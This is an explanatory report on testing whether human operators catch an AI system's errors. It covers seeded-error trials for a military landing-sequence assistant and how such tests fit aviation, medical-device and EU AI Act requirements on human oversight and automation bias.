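The test team first runs the assistant on recorded traffic to learn how often it is wrong in each situation. The team can later use the mistakes it finds as seeded errors. It also measures how long controllers need to check a sequence.

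The AI office recommends putting systems in front of operational users early and often. Even a trial of ten controllers, with one seeded error each, can expose a bad design. If the true acceptance rate is 50 percent, there is a 99 percent chance that at least two of the ten will accept the error. The team can then watch recordings, ask those controllers what they noticed and change the display. A trial this small can't show that a design is safe, because ten rejections would still be consistent with an acceptance rate of 25 percent.

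#### Operational test

Reviewers examine the developmental results at a readiness review before operational testing begins. The US Department of Defense expects them to ask whether people can readily detect and stop unintended behavior. Safety authorities, who have to approve the involvement of service personnel, will probably want evidence on the same point. The program should report how often controllers rejected bad sequences in developmental trials, because being able to reject any sequence is no protection if controllers don't notice the bad ones.

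The operational test agency then runs the full test with controllers from ordinary units. It should keep the seeded errors secret from the supplier and the controllers' units, because either could otherwise prepare the controllers for those errors.

### British practice under JSP 936

Britain has firmer rules on some of these points. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) is a directive for all defence projects that include AI. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones.

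Projects must write human factors requirements with acceptance criteria. They must involve users in testing, including after retraining an AI system, which matters because a more accurate model can make its operators less careful. They must also set performance targets and demonstrate them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. The directive lets each project choose the figures.

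A recommendation on digital systems is directly relevant to automation bias. When an AI advises an operator, the project should identify the operator's other sources of information, and where they come from, to understand how much the AI may influence decisions. For the landing-sequence assistant, the list would include the radar, the flight data and the pilots' radio calls, ideally with the time needed to check each one.

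Two other provisions of JSP 936 need care. If an AI replaces or assists an existing method, the directive allows a project to show that overall performance is at least equivalent. But overall performance can improve while people miss more of the system's errors, as it did in Skitka's flight experiment. The directive also recommends that an expert do additional checks on AI output that supports important or risky decisions. Those checks add less protection than expected if the expert and the operator each leave the checking to the other.

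It is hard to tell how far British projects follow the directive. A cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many supporting tools were still in development. The ministry's existing human factors process, which JSP 936 requires for military equipment, does not specifically address AI. *Supporting Resources*, a web page from a project with the ministry's research laboratory, says that the second part of JSP 936, an ethical risk assessment toolkit, was not available to the public. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether it contains a method for measuring automation bias.

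The US guidance is more useful to a tester deciding what to measure, but the British directive gives a project manager a stronger reason to pay for the test. A program in either country still has to set its own pass mark.

### A sample acceptance criterion

The pass mark should depend on how much harm the Air Force can tolerate. Suppose at most 1 percent of the assistant's sequences in heavy traffic contain an unsafe gap, and the Air Force decides it can tolerate 20 unsafe gaps per 10,000 recommendations, given the other safeguards against a crash. The assistant will propose up to 100 unsafe gaps in those 10,000 recommendations, so controllers must accept fewer than 20 percent of them.

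The criterion below tests that limit, along with two others for missed emergencies and rejected good advice. All the figures are illustrative.

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Operators | 30 controllers from several bases, with the same mix of trainees and experienced staff as in service, and no earlier involvement with the assistant |
| Preparation | The standard training course, then four simulator sessions without seeded errors |
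| Conditions | Heavy traffic, the usual radio calls and duties, all current tools, and the same rules on using the assistant as in service |
| Wrong recommendation | One unsafe gap per controller, chosen from several real mistakes, with the contrary evidence where it would normally be |
| Missing alert | One fuel shortage per controller, which the pilot reports by radio and the assistant does not flag |
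| Correct recommendation | One surprising but correct new order per controller, which moves an aircraft with an emergency to the front |
| Pass mark | No more than two controllers accept the unsafe gap, none misses the fuel shortage, and no more than two leave the aircraft with the emergency waiting |
| Confidence | 95 percent for each of three claims: controllers accept fewer than 20 percent of unsafe gaps, miss fewer than 10 percent of fuel shortages and wrongly reject fewer than 20 percent of such new orders |
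| Retest | After a new or retrained model, a change to the display, data sources or duties, a move to a different kind of airfield, or a warning from service records; and after six months of use in any case |

The third part of the test prevents controllers from passing by rejecting everything. The order of the three events should vary between controllers, because noticing one problem may make them more alert to the next. A comparison group should face the same traffic without the assistant. If that group also misses the fuel shortage, the Air Force needs to fix its radio procedures as well as consider the assistant's influence.

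Thirty controllers are enough to support the three claims, but a good team could still fail. A team that accepts 5 percent of unsafe gaps has an 81 percent chance of passing that part. If it also wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct new orders and misses 1 percent of fuel shortages, its chance of passing all three parts is about 49 percent, assuming the results are independent. The Air Force can pay for a larger test or accept the risk of failing a good team. It should also decide beforehand what follows a failure. Repeating the test until the team passes would defeat its purpose, so a second attempt should follow a change to the system or the training and use new controllers.

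A supplier may object to being judged on controllers it didn't train. The contract can set requirements for what the supplier can influence, such as the assistant's error rate and the time a trained controller needs to check a sequence. The Air Force can then decide whether to put the assistant into service based on how well the controllers and the assistant perform together. Dividing responsibility this way also helps prevent disputes over failures that neither side was assigned to prevent.

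### Monitoring and retesting after fielding

The AI office's advice also covers systems in service. It recommends fielding AI in phases, such as a limited rollout to selected users, and setting performance thresholds that trigger intervention. It also notes that personnel often become less engaged in their work as AI takes over tasks, so evaluations after fielding should cover the people as well as the machine. JSP 936 likewise requires monitoring of both the AI's performance and its operating environment.

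The Air Force needs a second threshold, for accepted errors, because a threshold for the assistant's accuracy would not detect that controllers had stopped checking its recommendations. The nightly comparison with flight records suggested earlier can provide the data. After every 20 wrong recommendations, the program office counts how many the controllers accepted, and four or more acceptances trigger a retest.

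If controllers accept 5 percent of wrong recommendations, a batch of 20 wrong recommendations will trigger a false warning less than 2 percent of the time. If their acceptance rate has risen to 30 percent, the batch will trigger a warning 89 percent of the time. A base that receives 100 recommendations a day, of which 1 percent are wrong, would complete a batch about every three weeks. Smaller bases could combine their records, although that might hide a problem at one of them.

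This count includes only errors that appear in the flight records, so it would leave out an emergency that a pilot reported by radio and everybody missed. To catch such errors, the Air Force can review a sample of radio recordings and include missing alerts in each retest.

While a retest is under way, the Air Force may need to restrict the assistant to light traffic or switch it off. JSP 936 requires projects to halt the use of a system safely if it presents unacceptable ethical risks, including severe harm. Commanders should know in advance who can make that decision, because a unit that depends on the assistant may be reluctant to give it up.

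### Cost, schedule and inexperienced test crews

Brookings points out that human performance is difficult and expensive to evaluate because people don't produce automatic measurements as machines do. Someone has to record their performance by hand, for a representative range of users and situations. Testing the person and the machine separately would not avoid this cost, because individual results don't predict how the team will perform.

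The sample test is still fairly modest. It takes 720 hours of controllers' time, or about 18 working weeks for one person, if each of the 30 controllers spends five half-days in the simulator and each of 30 more spends one half-day in the comparison group. Simulators, planners and observers cost extra. Some sessions could replace simulator training the controllers would have done anyway. The simulator can record automatically whether each controller accepted the unsafe gap, so observers are mainly needed to find out why.

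Many systems don't need the full test. The Air Force can skip it and monitor the system in service if it could tolerate the harm from operators accepting every error. An AI that suggests wording for routine memos might qualify. For systems that can kill people, the Patriot shootdowns show the danger of assuming that operators will compensate for known errors.

Scheduling is a harder problem, because developers of machine learning systems often train several models before they find a satisfactory one. The US Department of Defense warns that this makes it difficult to book test facilities and specific personnel on time. Having to wait for 30 controllers after every update would also discourage developers from making useful improvements.

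Testers can save time by keeping a library of recorded traffic and running the old and new models on it. If the new model makes the same kinds of errors at about the same rate and the display hasn't changed, a short trial with a few controllers may be enough. If errors have become much rarer or look different, the earlier acceptance rate no longer applies, and the program needs the full test. A security fix that doesn't affect the assistant's output shouldn't require a trial with controllers.

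The most serious objection is that test crews haven't had the half a year of correct recommendations that makes people stop checking them. Four simulator sessions can't reproduce that experience, so passing the assessment before fielding is evidence only about new users.

US programs could deal with this between Milestone C, which allows limited production, and the decision on full production. Controllers at the first bases to receive the assistant could use it for six months and then take the seeded-error test with new errors. During those months, the Air Force should limit the assistant to conditions, perhaps light traffic, in which it could tolerate the harm if controllers accepted every error. If the acceptance rate had risen to 30 percent, a group of 30 controllers would almost certainly fail the test. If the first bases have fewer controllers, 14 are enough to support the 20 percent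 limit for unsafe gaps, provided that none of them accepts one.

Six months in light traffic may not create the same habits as six months in heavy traffic, so the Air Force should lift the restriction gradually and repeat the test. If an urgent program can't wait that long, it can field the system with the restriction in place, but the officials who approve wider use should know that nobody has tested experienced operators.

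## Adding the assessment to aviation, medical and EU conformity checks

A defence ministry can test a system with its own operators before buying it, but civil regulators usually have to judge a product from the manufacturer's evidence, often before anyone knows exactly who will use it. None of the civil rules in this section requires a test with seeded errors, but each has a place where one would fit.

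### The flight-deck rule

US aviation rule 25.1302 (current text in eCFR, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*) covers equipment that the pilots of large aircraft use from their seats. The manufacturer has to show that trained pilots can safely do every task the equipment is for. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage errors reasonably expected in service. The manufacturer doesn't have to account for poor manual flying, recklessness or sabotage.

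The rule doesn't mention over-reliance, but it arguably covers it. A pilot who stops checking an automated route after a thousand correct ones is making a predictable error, and is hardly reckless. The European version, in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, supports this reading, because it covers errors by crews who are "acting in good faith". (EASA is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.)

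*Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how to comply. A manufacturer can compare the design with an approved one, describe it, analyse it, or try it out with pilots in evaluations and formal tests. The FAA expects more rigorous evidence for designs that are newer, more complex or more closely tied to other systems.

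That makes sense for most design faults, but it could miss automation bias, because pilots are likely to check a familiar system least. Suppose an update halves a route planner's errors and leaves its display unchanged. The manufacturer might offer a "statement of similarity" to the old version, even though pilots may now check its routes less.

To choose what to test, a manufacturer can start from *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), a method from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) for predicting crew errors under this rule. It covers errors of commission and omission, but in human reliability work those terms usually mean any wrong or missed action, so an analyst also has to ask what the crew would do if the automation were wrong or silent.

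A seeded error would fit into the trials with pilots. The FAA wants trial scenarios to take crew errors into account, and warns that a trial without any errors may only mean that the scenarios were too simple. It also suggests letting the crew review a temporary flight plan before accepting it, to catch mistakes. A tester could insert into such a plan a descent below the chart's minimum altitude and see whether pilots catch it or just press "accept".

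Setting a pass mark is difficult. According to the FAA, no validated method can reliably predict the probability of crew errors, and it isn't feasible to set a criterion for how often they occur in such trials. This is a fair objection to using a small test as proof of safety, because the usual target for failures that could destroy an aircraft is less than one per billion flight hours, far below any rate that a test with seeded errors could confirm. But a manufacturer can still use a small trial to find a bad design. If five of ten crews accept the low descent, the display needs work, even if the precise error rate is unknown.

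The manufacturer should agree on the trial with the FAA beforehand so that it counts towards approval, which the FAA calls earning "certification credit". The FAA says that pilots' errors in a trial may come from the design, the procedures, too little training or an unrealistically hard scenario. A comparison group flying without the planner would help to show whether the planner caused the errors.

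### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX accidents show the danger of basing a safety assessment on a human response that nobody has properly tested. MCAS, the software involved in both crashes, relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that sensor failed, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it promptly, so it rated the hazard as less severe than it would have without that assumption.

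Boeing tried this in a simulator, but the NTSB found that the simulation reproduced only the movement of the tail surface that MCAS controlled, not the sensor failure that could cause it. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to work out what was wrong while dealing with all of these, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

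The MCAS case was a failure to test how pilots would respond, not a plain case of automation bias. MCAS gave the pilots no advice to accept, and they fought what it did while knowing too little about it. The case belongs in an assessment of automation bias because a manufacturer can make the same mistake with a system that gives recommendations. It could write "the pilot will reject a wrong route" in the safety assessment, then test only an obvious error on a quiet flight.

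The FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020 with software that compares two sensors, activates MCAS only once per event and never pushes harder than the pilots can counteract with the control column. It also required simulator training, after regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and Europe had crews with different levels of experience try the proposed training. In December 2020, the US Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew.

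The redesign made safety depend less on the pilots, which is a better safeguard than asking them to react faster. For future designs, the NTSB's more important recommendation was that the FAA develop robust methods for checking assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures. A seeded-error test is one such method, provided that the tester simulates the cause of the error and all of that cause's other effects.

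### European work on AI in aviation

The flight-deck rule predates current AI and doesn't apply to ground equipment, such as the landing-sequence assistant. EASA is writing rules for AI that will apply more widely. It sorts AI into four levels by its relationship with the user. At Level 0, the AI has no direct user and no link to decisions. At Level 1, it assists a person. At Level 2, it cooperates with the person and takes some decisions or actions under human oversight. At Level 3, it may operate with little or no human intervention. The landing-sequence assistant would be at Level 1, because the controller approves every sequence.

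EASA's proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, turns the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into detailed specifications for aviation. EASA wants the framework to start with the parts of aviation that the Act names and extend to others later. According to Unmanned Airspace, an industry news site, the proposal covers human factors for Level 1 and 2 AI, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

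These rules will probably cover automation bias, because the AI Act requirements behind them mention it by name. EASA included the passage that does so in a presentation that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, has published. If the final specifications require manufacturers to show that people can oversee the AI effectively, a seeded-error test would give direct evidence of how well controllers oversee the assistant.

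Level 3 systems, whose users may be remote or absent, need a different assessment. EASA has consulted on technical guidance for them. Testing whether someone accepts a wrong recommendation makes no sense if nobody has to accept anything. If a remote supervisor is supposed to step in, the tester should instead measure the failures that supervisor misses.

A company without human factors specialists could start with the SafeTeam Consortium's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023). The method has three phases, in which the company describes how people do the work now, divides the tasks between person and machine, and looks for risks in the new design. The consortium aims to achieve 80 percent of the results for 20 percent of the cost, and says that the method complements a company's existing development and validation tools. The method could supply scenarios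 for a test, but the company would need to get the test itself from elsewhere.

### Human factors validation of medical devices

Medical device checks are the most convenient place to add a seeded-error test, because manufacturers of many devices already have to watch representative users operate them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the process in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The manufacturer lists the "critical tasks", those that could cause serious harm if a user does them wrongly or not at all. People from each main user group carry out these tasks in realistic simulated conditions, and the manufacturer records and investigates every mistake.

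The FDA sets no maximum error rate. The manufacturer has to explain why each serious mistake happened and show either that a design change has fixed it or that the remaining risk is acceptable. In one way this is stricter than a numerical pass mark, because a single dangerous mistake needs an explanation even if 14 other people got the task right.

The guidance contains no specific test for automation bias, and a manufacturer can easily overlook the bias. For example, a program might mark possible aneurysms on brain scans. If the critical tasks are opening the scan, reading the marks and recording a diagnosis, radiologists could do all of them perfectly on cases where the program is right. The manufacturer should add the tasks of dismissing a mark on a healthy artery and finding an aneurysm that the program missed. Both tasks require seeded errors, and the radiologists must not know which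 cases contain them.

The usual number of participants, the FDA's recommended minimum of 15 from each user group, is enough to discover most design problems but too few to measure how often they occur. If radiologists miss 10 percent of unmarked aneurysms, there is a 21 percent chance that none of 15 radiologists will miss the one in the test. To support a claim that they miss fewer than 10 percent, the manufacturer would need 29 radiologists with no misses.

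Timing is also a limitation. The gap between training and testing lets participants forget some of what they learned, and in some cases the FDA accepts a gap of only an hour. That may be realistic for a device that a nurse uses soon after training, but it doesn't show how a radiologist would behave after using a reliable program for six months. To find that out, a hospital would have to repeat the test with its own staff.

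### US guidance on clinical decision support

Some medical software doesn't go through this kind of validation because US law doesn't count it as a device. In 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from medical information such as test results and guidelines. It must give recommendations to health professionals, not patients, and let them review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

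In its January 2026 revision of the guidance on these criteria, the FDA names automation bias, including commission and omission errors, and says that it increases when people have to act urgently, because they lack time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion and remains a device. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules on a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from facts such as blood pressure and smoking, but it still oversees a version that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

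The FDA's evidence that time pressure increases automation bias is thin. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis, includes the criticism that the FDA's passage rests on a single paper from 2004. There is still little direct evidence that time pressure makes people accept more wrong advice. However, the FDA's conclusion doesn't depend on such evidence, because a doctor who has no time to review the basis for a recommendation can't review it, whether or not time pressure also increases bias.

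The revision moved the passage on automation bias to the fourth criterion, according to Cooley. It fits there because the fourth criterion is about whether a professional can check the software. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and what is missing for a particular patient. But a doctor may have all of this on the screen and still accept the software's recommendation without reading any of it.

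The FDA says in its guidance that developers may in some cases need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion, which leaves room for a better test. A developer could have the software recommend an antibiotic that the patient's record lists as an allergy, and count how many doctors prescribe it. To test for omission errors, the developer could suppress a warning about a dangerous drug interaction.

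Developers of exempt software have little incentive to test whether doctors rely mainly on it, because the exemption spares them FDA oversight and evidence of such reliance might call the exemption into question. A hospital should therefore ask for test results when it buys exempt software, or run a small test itself.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems, called providers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in education, credit, asylum and criminal justice, and AI that acts as a safety component in certain regulated products.

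Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias, requiring that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Laux and Ruschemeier, who analyse the law in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They found little in the Act's history to explain why it mentions only this one. The European Parliament had referred to experiments on automation bias and called for safety by design and proper training, but the recitals (the Act's explanatory introduction) no longer mention this risk.

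These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas of use and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Delays to the technical standards were a main reason for the postponement. The European Commission requested the standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, and the two bodies were still drafting them when Laux and Ruschemeier wrote in 2025. Once the EU adopts such a "harmonised" standard, a provider who follows it can presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Until then, each provider has to work out for itself what Article 14 requires.

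A provider can plan a seeded-error test before a standard exists. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set in advance, and the wrong-advice acceptance rate could be one of those metrics. The technical documentation must also include an assessment of the human oversight measures, and the test results would fit there. For most systems in the listed areas, the provider checks its own compliance, so an outside body might not ask why the documentation contains no such test.

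### What the law can demand of providers and deployers

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act places the duty on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. Only the provider has an explicit duty concerning awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider controls the design, interface and instructions, while the deployer controls the workload, training and working environment. Even with a well-designed interface, bank staff may rely too much on the system if they have only 30 seconds to check each credit decision.

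Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier read it together with Article 14 and conclude that deployers, too, must enable awareness of the bias, as far as they control its causes. They call this reading plausible, but courts do not have to accept it. A deployer could answer that the legislators named automation bias in Article 14 and could have done the same in Article 26. Even then, it would be hard to argue that someone given 30 seconds for a check that takes two minutes has the "necessary support".

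#### Awareness or results

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers can't satisfy Article 14 just by adding a notice that people tend to over-rely on AI. The article also requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that changes nothing doesn't achieve that. They want the law to require measures that make automation bias less likely. The evidence supports them, since training and prompts to verify have had little success so far. Even an operator who knows all about automation bias can miss a wrong aircraft type on a second screen.

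They go further and suggest that automation bias, if it occurs, could be evidence that the provider or deployer has failed in its duty. Treating a single case as enough would be too strict, because operators accept some errors in almost every experiment and every provider would therefore be in breach. A workable rule needs a threshold, such as the acceptance rate that a provider commits to under Article 9, and the rate has to be measured over more than one decision.

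#### Proving it afterwards

Breaches can lead to substantial fines, but Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that a breach would be easy to prove. A single decision rarely shows that someone was biased, and re-enacting the work as an experiment would probably cost too much. They expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could study the instructions that overseers received or look for suspiciously fast approvals in the records.

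Often there is also no agreed right answer. In one of the paper's examples, a company sells software that selects job candidates and promises that the selection rate for minority groups will be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The software then picks four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, below the promised 80 percent. But the employer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies less on such statistics than on context. Without agreement on whether the selection was wrong, no one can tell whether the person who approved it over-relied on the software.

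This argument is stronger for hiring than for landing aircraft, and it matters less before a system goes on sale than in court afterwards. A tester can use only cases on which experts agree, such as an applicant whose degree the software has overlooked. The results can show that the oversight was weak from the start, and a regulator can act on that without working out what anyone was thinking. They won't prove that an overseer was biased on a particular day.

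#### A standard that follows the research

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to current research on how people interact with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with findings on all the relevant biases. This would correct the Act's narrow focus on automation bias, which may lead providers to design systems that people reject too often. An applicant can also be denied a loan or a job because someone wrongly overruled a good system.

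They describe testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible "gold standard", but expect legislators and standards bodies to find it too expensive. Their alternative is a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

Providers could tick every item on a checklist and still sell a system whose errors people accept. No one has shown that a checklist, or any published hazard analysis method, predicts over-reliance, and research findings, such as those on workload and explanations, conflict too much to produce a clear list. A checklist would be cheap, but the test isn't always expensive. A provider could run it once with typical users for each major version, and a deployer whose conditions are very different could repeat a smaller one. Standards could reserve the test for systems that would cause serious harm if overseers accepted every error.

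#### Systems that escape Article 14

A provider can avoid these duties by concluding that its system isn't high-risk. The Act allows this for some systems in the listed areas, for example if the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The provider makes this judgement itself before the system goes on sale. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can turn a system that only "supports" a decision into one that effectively makes it. They suggest that providers should have to check the safeguards in Article 14 before they claim the exception. Providers could use a seeded-error test for this check, because a human review that misses most errors isn't a proper review.

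EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court looked at what had decisively determined the outcome, not just at who formally made the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that a decision may count as automated even if the provider and deployer have complied with the AI Act.

### Comparing the regimes

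| Regime | Evidence about the user | Over-reliance named | Pass criterion | Duty to monitor after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight-deck equipment (25.1302, US and EU) | Proof that trained crews can do their tasks and manage expected errors, from comparison, analysis or trials | Not in the rule | No error rate; the authority judges the evidence | Manufacturers report certain failures and defects |
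| Medical devices (US) | For many devices, a test of critical tasks with about 15 people from each user group | No specific test | No error rate; remaining risk must be acceptable | Manufacturers report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions |
| Exempt decision-support software (US) | Information that lets professionals review each recommendation; sometimes usability testing | Yes, in guidance | Professionals can review the basis and need not rely primarily on the software | None under device law |
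| High-risk AI (EU, from December 2027 and August 2028) | Design, instructions and documentation for effective oversight | Yes, in Article 14 | Thresholds that the provider sets in advance | Providers monitor performance and report serious incidents; deployers monitor use |

The monitoring duties depend largely on someone noticing that something went wrong, so many of the errors that operators accept will go undetected. A manufacturer or employer can find these errors by comparing the system's past outputs with what later turned out to be true, as in the nightly check of flight records.

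A company that sells in several markets can use one test for more than one regulatory regime. For the aneurysm program, the company could expand the usual US validation from 15 radiologists to 29, include a false mark and an unmarked aneurysm for each radiologist, and set the passing threshold in advance. The same results could support the program's European documentation if the participants also represent the radiologists who will use the program there.
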